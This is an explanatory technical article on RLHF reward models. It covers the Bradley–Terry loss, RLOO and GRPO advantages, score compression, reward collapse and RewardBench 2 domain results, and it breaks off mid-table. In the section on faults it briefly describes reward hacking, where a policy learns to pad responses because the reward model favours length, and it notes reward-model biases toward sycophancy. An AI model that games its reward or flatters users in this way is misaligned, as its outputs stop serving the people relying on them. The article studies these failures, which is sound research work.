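# How well one reward model scores different kinds of prompts, and what training loses when its scores bunch together

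## How a reward model scores responses and what the policy learns from the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response to a prompt a single number, the score. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can easily write down as a rule, such as tone or tact.

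One reward model often scores prompts of every kind. OpenAI trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and used it for policies of all sizes, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Such a model has to score a slightly better algebra solution above a slightly worse one, and do the same for two short stories. If it fails on some kinds of prompt, the policy's training on those prompts suffers, and how much depends on the formula that converts scores into updates.

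### The steps of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and training a reward model on them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

The preferences come as pairs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response suggests apologizing, giving a reasonable explanation and proposing a new deadline. The rejected response advises the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Annotators can also rank more than two responses. The InstructGPT team had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

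Engineers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number. They then train the whole model until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones.

The human annotators take no part from here on, so what they cared about affects the policy only if the reward model's scores reflect it. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm updates the policy. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

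### The Bradley–Terry loss

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The usual one for reward models goes back to a 1952 model of paired contests by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which statisticians have used to rank sports teams. Each contestant has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. For responses, the strength is e raised to the power of the score r. Dividing top and bottom by A's strength then gives

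P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a score difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

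The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other. If the gap is only 0.1, the loss is 0.64, hardly better than the 0.69 it would be if both responses got the same score.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt leaves that difference unchanged, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B), and Lambert notes that the preference probability therefore stays the same. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) proves that any such prompt offset leaves the loss, the ranking within each prompt and every pairwise accuracy (the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as the reference labels do) unchanged. Training on preferences therefore doesn't determine whether the responses to a maths prompt average 4 and those to a poetry prompt −1, or the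 other way round. Training on absolute ratings, such as marks out of ten, would constrain these averages, because the loss would penalise scores that are too high or too low for the prompt.

Changing the scale of the scores changes the loss. For example, multiplying every score by a tenth turns a predicted preference probability of 73% into 52%. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain what the scale measures in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They assume that each response has a fixed true value, that each annotator judges it with a personal bias, and that the differences between those biases follow the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. A gap of one point then means that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the better response 73% of the time. The score gap therefore tracks how reliably people agree on a pair, which may differ from how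 much better one response is.

Training does not always produce as large a score gap between two responses as the preferences justify. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) traces one cause to the loss function. When the reward model's internal representations of two responses are close together, the pair produces only a weak update, even if the model currently ranks the two responses wrongly. This problem is most likely when the responses differ subtly.

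### From scores to advantages

A score of 2 is good if the policy's other responses to the prompt scored 0 and bad if they scored 5. Training algorithms therefore convert each score into an advantage, which is how much better the response scored than the other responses to the same prompt. The update multiplies the advantage by the direction of change in the policy that would make the response more probable. A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

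Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied an algorithm called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to RLHF. It compares each response with the average of the rest:

RLOO advantage = score − mean of the other responses' scores.

Leaving a response's own score out of the comparison keeps the estimate unbiased. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, needs an additional model to predict the expected score. RLOO estimates it from the scores of the other samples.

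Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, also compares responses within a group, and adds a division:

GRPO advantage = (score − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

The standard deviation measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) averages the squared deviations over all the responses in the group, while other implementations divide by one fewer, which changes the numbers a little. Programmers also add a small constant to the denominator of the advantage, as in *OR Else* (2026), so that a group with identical scores gets advantages of zero instead of causing a division by zero.

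Lambert shows that GRPO without division by the standard deviation, a variant known as Dr. GRPO, gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by a constant that depends only on group size. For a reward model with narrow scores, then, the main difference between GRPO and RLOO is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### The penalty for drifting

Training a policy only to maximise the score damages the coherence of its writing, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues call a penalty crucial. The usual penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the divergence, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

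RLOO normally subtracts the penalty from the score before it computes the advantage. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation first, then adds the penalty as a separate term in the loss. If the scores become ten times smaller, the penalty becomes ten times larger relative to them in RLOO, but its relative size stays the same in GRPO because the standard deviation shrinks with the scores. Many developers who train on reasoning tasks with automatic checks now turn the penalty off, according to Lambert, but it remains standard in RLHF.

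### Four responses, scored in different ways

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt, and that A is truly the best, followed by B, C and D. A good reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The other responses to A's prompt average (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0, so A's RLOO advantage is 2. For B the others average one third, which leaves 0.67. For GRPO, the group mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.12, so A gets 1.5 / 1.12 = 1.34. (Implementations that divide by one fewer response would give A 1.16.)

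The table shows the same calculations for four altered sets of scores, without the KL penalty. Its last column counts how many of the six possible pairs the reward model ranks correctly.

| Case | Scores of A, B, C, D | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good scores | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 6 of 6 |
| Compressed | 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.2, 0.07, −0.07, −0.2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 6 of 6 |
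| Offset of 5 | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 6 of 6 |
| A and B swapped | 1, 2, 0, −1 | 0.67, 2, −0.67, −2 | 0.45, 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 | 5 of 6 |
| Compressed, with noise | 0.1, 0.25, −0.05, 0 | 0.03, 0.23, −0.17, −0.10 | 0.22, 1.53, −1.09, −0.65 | 4 of 6 |

Compressing the scores to a tenth of their original spread also shrinks RLOO's advantages to a tenth. It doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. Both algorithms subtract a mean, which removes any constant offset in the scores.

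Compressing the scores also limits how far training with a KL penalty can shift the policy toward better responses. Zeng and colleagues give the policy that best balances score against penalty. It multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible responses, the reference model writes each a quarter of the time, and β is 1. Under the good scores, the ideal policy writes A 64% of the time, B 24%, C 9% and D 3%. Under the compressed scores, the figures are 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. The order is the same, but even a perfectly trained policy writes the worst response about one time in five. An offset of 5 would again have no effect, because it would multiply all four weights by the same number and the rescaling would cancel it.

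### Four faults, and what accuracy can detect

**Wrong order** is the most obvious fault. In the table, swapping A and B leaves five pairs in six correct, an accuracy of 83%, but training now reinforces the second-best response most strongly. Real reward models make such mistakes systematically. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and overconfidence, as well as a bias towards the styles of particular models. A reward model that favours length will consistently score padded responses above concise ones, and the policy will learn to pad. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the responses get no better. Pairwise accuracy detects wrong order if the test includes pairs that the bias would cause the model to misrank. A test in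 which the longer response is nearly always the better one would miss a preference for length.

**Score compression** means that the scores are closer together than the real differences in quality between the responses warrant. Accuracy cannot detect it, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. If compression affected every prompt equally, an engineer could compensate with a larger step size and a smaller β. But no single step size can correct compression that affects only some kinds of prompt. For example, if one RLOO batch contained a maths prompt with the good scores from the table and a poetry prompt with the compressed scores, the maths prompt would supply ten-elevenths of the total push on the policy.

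Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only "order consistency", meaning that its scores must rank responses correctly but may otherwise stretch or squeeze the true values. That is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but in RLOO the margins between scores also matter, because they set the size of the update.

**Prompt offset** also has no effect on accuracy, and it does no harm in RLOO or GRPO. It causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to find the prompts on which a policy does badly. It also matters for simpler algorithms, such as a version of REINFORCE described by Ahmadian and colleagues that subtracts a running average of all scores so far, whatever the prompt. If that average is 0.5 and one prompt has an offset of 5, the four responses are left with 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5 after the subtraction, and the update pushes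 the policy towards all of them, including the worst. These pushes cancel out over enough samples, but until then they make training more erratic.

**Noise** is error with no consistent direction. Rewording one sentence of an argument may raise its score slightly on one prompt, and a similar change may lower the score on the next. The last row of the table adds errors of −0.1, 0.15, −0.05 and 0.1 to the compressed scores, which puts two of the six pairs in the wrong order. The same errors on the good scores would give 1.9, 1.15, −0.05 and −0.9, with every pair still in the correct order. The same noise therefore does more harm when the scores are closer together, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges the noise along with everything else. Noise affects accuracy only when it is large enough to reverse pairs, and even then accuracy doesn't show whether the cause was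 noise or a systematic mistake. The reference labels are also noisy. On a pair where annotators agree only 52% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match a single annotator's label barely more than half the time.

Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine how strong a training signal a reward model provides. Two reward models can both reach 100% on the four responses above while one gives RLOO a signal ten times as strong as the other's.

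### The same task on four types of prompt

Reasoning, factual, creative and safety prompts all require the reward model to distinguish between similar-looking responses, but the difference it has to detect varies greatly with the kind of prompt.

A reasoning prompt might say that a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 20%, and ask for the final price. Two responses both reach £100 after the rise. One takes 20% off £100 and correctly arrives at £80. The other calculates 20% of the original £80, subtracts that £16 from £100 and arrives at £84. The two responses may share 90% of their words, but a program could tell them apart without a reward model by comparing the final number with the answer key.

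Suppose a user gives a factual prompt, asking who first climbed Mount Everest and when. Two responses name Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay in the same confident tone, but one correctly gives the year as 1953 and the other gives 1954. The reward model can't detect the error from the response's style or logic, so it must have the correct date stored.

A creative prompt might ask for the opening line of a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work. One response begins, "He trimmed the lamp, though the ships had steered by satellite for nine years." The other begins, "It was a dark and lonely night, and the old keeper knew that everything was about to change." Many readers would prefer the first for its specific detail, but others would not, and there is no correct answer to check the responses against.

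The safety prompt is a question about how much paracetamol is too much. Both responses correctly give the usual adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, but only one adds that liver damage can begin before a person feels ill, and that anyone who has taken more should get medical help at once. The shorter response contains no error and breaks no obvious rule, but it is worse because the person asking may already have taken too much.

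Each time an annotator compares these responses, the resulting record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The standard data format does not include how large the difference was, or whether it was in a sum, a date, the wording or a missing warning.

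## What training on rankings teaches about different kinds of prompt

Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that a reward model trained on rankings can end up scoring responses to very different prompts in the same pattern. They call this reward collapse, and it happens when the model fits its training rankings closely enough. Responses to "what is the capital city of New Zealand" are right or wrong, so each should score either high or low. When the prompt asks for a short story about the user's best friend, they would like the scores to spread evenly across the range. They predicted the collapse from the training objective before they observed it in a trained model.

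In reward collapse, the scores no longer reflect whether the responses to a prompt were nearly equal or far apart in quality. This differs from score compression because the scores can still cover the whole available range.

### Why one pattern is best for every prompt

Song and colleagues describe training as maximising a utility, which amounts to minimising a loss with the sign reversed. For each prompt x, an annotator ranks n responses from y₁, the best, to yₙ, the worst. The reward model R gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts R to maximise

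total utility = Σₓ Σ_(i<j) U(R(x, yᵢ) − R(x, yⱼ)).

The inner sum covers every pair of responses to one prompt, and the outer sum covers all the prompts. U is an increasing function, so wider gaps between the scores of better and worse responses raise the total. Choosing U(z) = log σ(kz), where k sets the scale, gives the negative of the Bradley–Terry loss.

The same U applies to every prompt. If the inner sum, S(r₁, …, rₙ), reaches its maximum, M, at only one set of scores r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ, then each prompt can contribute at most M, and N prompts at most N × M. The reward model reaches that total only by giving the best response to every prompt the score r̂₁, the second best r̂₂, and so on. These scores don't depend on the prompt's content or on how much the responses differ in quality.

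Theorem 1 covers reward models that come close to the maximum without reaching it. It assumes that U is strictly increasing and strongly concave with parameter μ, meaning that its slope falls by at least μ for each unit by which the gap grows. If

total utility ≥ N × M − μnε²/2,

then for every training prompt x there is a constant c(x) such that

|R(x, yᵢ) − r̂ᵢ − c(x)| ≤ ε for every response i.

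Once training comes close enough to the best possible total, every prompt's scores lie within ε of one common pattern, apart from an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt. RLOO and GRPO subtract this offset, so the advantages for these responses would be almost the same on every prompt.

### Four ranked responses

The common pattern depends on U. With four responses and U(z) = z, the six gaps add up to 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄. The first two scores have positive coefficients and the last two have negative ones, so the sum is largest when the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0.

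With U(z) = −1/z, the utility falls without limit as two scores approach each other, so the best scores keep their distance. Song and colleagues point out that the problem is the same as finding where electrons settle when they repel each other along a line. The outer scores go to 1 and 0. By symmetry the inner ones are 1 − a and a, and the task is to minimise

1 + 2/a + 2/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − 2a).

The minimum is at a ≈ 0.32, which gives the values 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0. The table also includes two versions of the Bradley–Terry utility, calculated the same way.

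| Utility U(z) | Best scores for four responses | Role |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Proposed for closed questions |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Proposed for mixed prompts |
| log σ(4z) | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | Scaling used in the experiments |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Proposed for open-ended prompts |

The bottom two rows barely differ, but the difference grows with longer rankings. As the number of responses grows, −1/z spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid always leaves a clump at each end. Another theorem in the paper shows that each clump contains at least 35% of the scores for log σ(z), and at least 3.5% for log σ(4z).

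These shapes would affect a policy's training. Under RLOO, scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 give advantages of 0.67, 0.67, −0.67 and −0.67, so training reinforces the top two responses equally. Scores of 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 give 0.67, 0.24, −0.24 and −0.67, so training reinforces the second-best story much less than the best.

### A different utility for each kind of prompt

To remedy this, Song and colleagues propose letting U depend on the prompt, with U(z) = z for closed questions, −1/z for open-ended ones, and the log-sigmoid for mixed prompts, such as a request for New Zealand's capital and some interesting stories about it. This requires classifying the prompts first. Annotators could rate each prompt's openness from −1 to 1 while they rank the responses, or a language model could rate it. A third option is to sample several responses and treat the prompt as open-ended if they vary a lot.

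The utility for closed questions gives the top half of the ranking a score of 1 and the bottom half 0, however many answers are correct. If only one of four answers correctly names Wellington, the second-ranked answer is wrong but still gets 1. If all four name Wellington, the annotator must have ranked them on something else, such as style, and two correct answers get 0. Matching the utility to the kind of prompt changes the shape of the scores, but it can't recover how good the responses were, because a ranking records only their order.

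### Two experiments

Song and colleagues first tested whether collapse happens in a language model. They trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on rankings from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They used 128 prompts with exactly five responses each, which gave ten pairs per prompt and 1,280 in all. Over ten passes through the data, the sets of five scores for different prompts converged on a single pattern, as the theory predicted. A model of this size can memorise 1,280 pairs in ten passes, so the setup strongly favoured collapse.

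The second experiment defined quality as length, with longer always better, so that the true quality of every response was known. The questions came from a dataset called LongForm and had long answers, each of which was cut to eight different lengths. Prompts were randomly labelled open-ended or closed, and a sentence added to each prompt showed its label, for example "Write either a short answer or a long answer." For open-ended prompts, the lengths ran almost evenly from 10 to 80 words. For closed prompts, they clustered around 30 and 60 words. The dataset had 8,192 training questions and 16 test questions, and the reward model was DeBERTa V3, a small text-classification model.

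With log σ(4z) as the utility for all prompts, closed and open-ended prompts began with different score patterns, which converged during training. At the end, the top two of the eight responses scored 1 and the bottom two scored 0 on both kinds of prompt. Using z for all prompts split the scores into two groups, and using −1/z for all prompts spread them evenly. Only the prompt-aware version, which used z for closed prompts and −1/z for open-ended ones, kept the score patterns different, and it did so on the test questions as well.

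The reward model's input included the added sentence identifying the kind of prompt, and the text itself showed the lengths. Under a single utility, the model still learned one pattern, which is good evidence for the theory. The remedy's success is weaker evidence, because the experimenters chose utilities whose shapes matched the lengths they had constructed. They also did not train a policy on the scores, and they leave the effect on language models to future research.

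### How far the result reaches

The theorem assumes scores between 0 and 1, but ordinary reward models have no such limits. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one whose scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on a single benchmark. Without limits, the Bradley–Terry utility has no maximum, because a wider gap between scores always improves it slightly. The scores therefore have no best pattern to converge on, and their spread depends partly on when training stops.

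The fit also has to be extremely close. For log σ(4z), μ is about 0.28. To guarantee that four scores lie within 0.1 of the pattern, a prompt's utility must be within 0.006 of its maximum, and the theorem's limit for the whole dataset is the same 0.006. That is less than 0.2% of the 3.3 a prompt's utility gains in going from four equal scores to the best pattern. Scores may come close to the pattern well before the guarantee applies, as they did in the experiments. But many developers stop training early, and Song and colleagues accept that this avoids collapse. They object that the stopping point is arbitrary and that the reward model may not yet have learned other important features.

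Most public preference datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, usually a single pair. With two responses and scores between 0 and 1, every increasing utility U is highest when the better response scores 1 and the other scores 0. A perfectly fitted model would therefore give a barely better response the same lead as a vastly better one, and choosing a different U for each prompt would change nothing. Repeated labels can prevent this when annotators disagree. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a gap of about 1 and rises if the gap widens. The theorem does not cover such disagreement because it assumes a single consistent ranking for each prompt.

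An ordinary reward model's scores are therefore unlikely to collapse completely. But rankings don't record how much better one response is than another, so if scores spread more widely on maths than on poetry, the cause must be indirect, such as how often annotators disagreed, how easily the reward model could distinguish the responses, or how long training lasted.

### Score gaps that barely depend on the prompt

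Because the responses in a ranked pair share a prompt, a reward model can often learn to rank them from their text alone. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They took pairs of responses from two of the datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a high-scoring reward model, and replaced each pair's prompt with prompts drawn at random. The score gaps stayed centred on their original values.

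To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split each score gap into two parts. The prompt-free part is the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related part is the remainder. An ordinary average over prompts would be a poor estimate of the prompt-free part, because one extreme prompt can dominate it. Suppose response A leads B by 10 points under one prompt and trails by 1 point under nine others. The average gap is +0.1 in A's favour, although the reward model prefers B nine times out of ten. They instead look for the number d that satisfies

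average over prompts of σ(gap − d) = ½.

Subtracting d leaves a remainder that favours neither response when averaged over prompts. In the example, with all ten prompts weighted equally, d is −0.78, which correctly shows a general preference for B. The actual method gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses. It finds d with a simple search, without training another model.

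Some of the prompt-free part of the score may be legitimate. An answer that dates the first ascent of Everest to 1954 is wrong whatever the user asked. But if the reward model has learned to favor length or polish on every prompt, it scores answers by the same standard whether the user asked for one line or an essay.

Mao and colleagues therefore change the order of training. At each step they update the reward model on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap and put the others back for later. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way on a dataset in which the preferred response was the longer one in 80% of pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 prompts in four categories (chat, difficult chat or "Chat-Hard", safety, and reasoning), each with a better and a worse response. Average accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.8%, and safety accuracy rose from 36.4% to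 45.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

For a second dataset, Mao and colleagues copied some of the pairs, added an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, and reversed the preference to match. The same two responses therefore appeared with opposite labels, and only the prompt showed which label applied. Models scored 46.4% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 51.6% after the reordered training. Those trained on the original data alone scored 52.0%, so the new order avoided nearly all of the drop. However, the models in both tests were weak, so the gains are limited evidence of how much a strong reward model would improve.

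### Compression at the scored token

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured how far apart a reward model's internal states for better and worse responses were, before and after further training on a narrow subject. They measured the states at the scored token, which is the last word or piece of a word in the response. They used two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and 1,000 preference pairs per run. In some runs, the labels favoured harmful medical or financial advice. In a control run, both responses gave sound medical advice and the label favoured the politer one.

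They then measured the angle between the internal states for the sound and harmful responses in 799 new pairs of advice. In the Llama-based model, the angle shrank from 27.6° to 3.5° after training on harmful preferences and to about 4° after the politeness training. In the Qwen-based model, it shrank from 31.3° to between 8° and 12° after the harmful training and to 8° in the control. The angle shrank much less when they averaged the internal states over the whole response, from 28.8° to 22.5° in the Llama-based model.

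The scores were also closer together after the politeness training. The Llama-based model's average score for sound advice had been 37 points above its average for harmful advice, and the gap fell to 3 points, though sound advice still scored higher in 90% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 3-point lead gives a 95% predicted probability that the sound advice is preferred, so the smaller gap isn't necessarily too small. Nearly all the configurations were run only once, and both reward models came from the same developer.

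### Training on how much better a response is

Annotators can also record directly how much better one response is. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and say whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. The annotators could not call a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. The team averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result to a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. Annotators found it hard to agree on strength. The raw judgements had an agreement score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The team discarded the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement and also left out the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.88, but it also removed many of the closest pairs, which a reward model would need to learn small differences.

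They compared three losses on the remaining data, where Δ is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

- regular: −log σ(Δ)
- margin: −log σ(Δ − m)
- scaled: −m log σ(Δ)

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher by at least roughly m. The scaled loss, which the paper introduces, counts a strong preference as if it appeared m times in the data. The table uses the slope of each loss to show how strongly it widens the gap between the scores.

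| Loss | Slightly better, gap of 1 | Much better, gap of 1 | Much better, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 1, the scaled loss and the margin loss both push the scores apart harder for the strong preference. At a gap of 4, the scaled loss has almost no effect, while the margin loss still pushes noticeably. Neither loss limits how large the gap can get, so if scores run from 0 to 1, fitting isolated pairs perfectly would still produce scores of 1 and 0 every time. The strength labels affect the scores because real training stops before reaching a perfect fit.

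Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

The scaled loss did best overall and gained most on Chat-Hard, where the task is to tell a good response from a great one. It did worse than the regular loss on reasoning. A model trained to predict separate helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 did about as well, at 93.0% on RewardBench, and further training with the scaled loss raised it to 93.7%. Ratings and comparisons seem to complement each other. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.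 RewardBench measures only accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) checked the score gaps in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They doubt that people can reliably rate how strong a preference is, so they have annotators compare two preferences and say which is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, training uses the current score gap between C and D as the margin that A must have over B. The two pairs can come from different prompts, so in principle annotators could train the reward model to put a larger gap between two algebra solutions than between two stories, which rankings within a single prompt can't do.

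Chittepu and colleagues give a version of the loss for reward models, but their experiments use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as an implicit score. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rated each response. They took the difference between the two ratings in each pair as its true gap, and the preference with the larger gap counted as stronger.

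They built the comparisons in two ways. The first used every preference equally often as the stronger of the two, which put many weak preferences into training. The second paired preferences at random, so strong preferences were the stronger of the two more often. The table compares both methods with ordinary DPO and with DPO versions of the margin and scaled losses. Correlation measures how well the implicit score gaps matched the true gaps (1 is perfect), and the win rate is against ordinary DPO.

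| Training | Accuracy | Correlation with true gaps | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| True gap as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Scaled by true gap | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, equal | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

Equal sampling produced by far the highest accuracy but the worst match with the true gaps. It ranked more close pairs correctly and more clear-cut pairs wrongly. Its policy produced worse responses than the policy from random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues suspect it overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. The scaled loss, which had done best for Wang and colleagues' reward models, gave the lowest win rate here.

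UltraRM, a larger reward model trained on the same dataset, determined the win rates. In a check, it agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the prompts. Random sampling's lead over true margins, 62.4% to 61.3%, is within the margin of error. The lead was clearer, 62.2% to 56.9%, in a smaller test on 5,000 preferences, where GPT-4.1-mini decided which preferences were stronger. People didn't make the comparisons in either test, so it is still unknown how reliably an annotator can say whether an algebra mistake is worse than a dull opening line.

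## The same reward models tested on maths, facts, instructions and safety

Researchers can measure how accurately a reward model tells good responses from bad ones on each kind of prompt. They don't need to train a policy on it first.

RewardBench was the usual test for some years, but the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which leading models score at least 20 points lower.

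### How RewardBench 2 works

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real users' conversations with chatbots, and none had appeared in an earlier test. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

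| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language models, which had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs, then people |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer | A majority vote among models' answers, then people |
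| Safety | 450 | It declines where written guidelines call for it | GPT-4o, then people |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the request, not a slightly altered one | No check of each response |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers | People |

A domain's difficulty depends partly on how its wrong responses were produced. For factuality, Malik and colleagues told models to insert subtle errors into some of the wrong responses and used the models' natural mistakes for the rest. Reward models were worse at spotting the natural mistakes. For safety, most recent models declined when they should, so the team had to get wrong responses from weaker models or by tricking better ones. A reward model can therefore do well on safety by recognising when to refuse, without having to compare two harmless answers about paracetamol where only one includes an important warning.

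The responses in the instruction domain come closest to differing in only one small way. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, and people checked that obeying the rule had not made the correct response worse in other ways.

### One model, six very different scores

The table shows percentage scores for six of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. An asterisk marks a generative reward model, which judges responses by writing out a verdict.

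| Model | Facts | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen, 72B)* | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 (27B) | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
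| INF-ORM (Llama, 70B) | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

QRM-Gemma-2 picks the right response to 96% of safety prompts and 37% of precise-instruction prompts, where guessing would give 25%. All 21 models do worst on precise instructions. Yet the programs that labelled these responses could sort them perfectly, because simple code can check whether a response follows the instruction, for example by testing for the letter u.

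In the paper's updated results, 18 of the 21 models score above 40% on precise instructions, and 12 score at least 70% on maths. The introduction's claim that leading models stay below 40% on instructions and 70% on maths is therefore out of date. With only 160 instruction prompts, chance can move a score by 7 or 8 points either way, so small differences between models on instructions mean little.

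The generative models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and does not mark the test as saturated. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a best accuracy of 92.1%. But its best result on precise instructions is 57.5%, lower than Skywork's 66.3%, so its records are incomplete.

### Why a reward model is better at some domains

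Malik and colleagues also trained about 120 reward models, which lets them separate the effect of the preference data from that of the underlying language model. They used 270,000 pairs from the Tulu project, which GPT-4o had judged, and 80,000 pairs that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets. The table gives each dataset's best result among reward models that started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

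| Preference data | Facts | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
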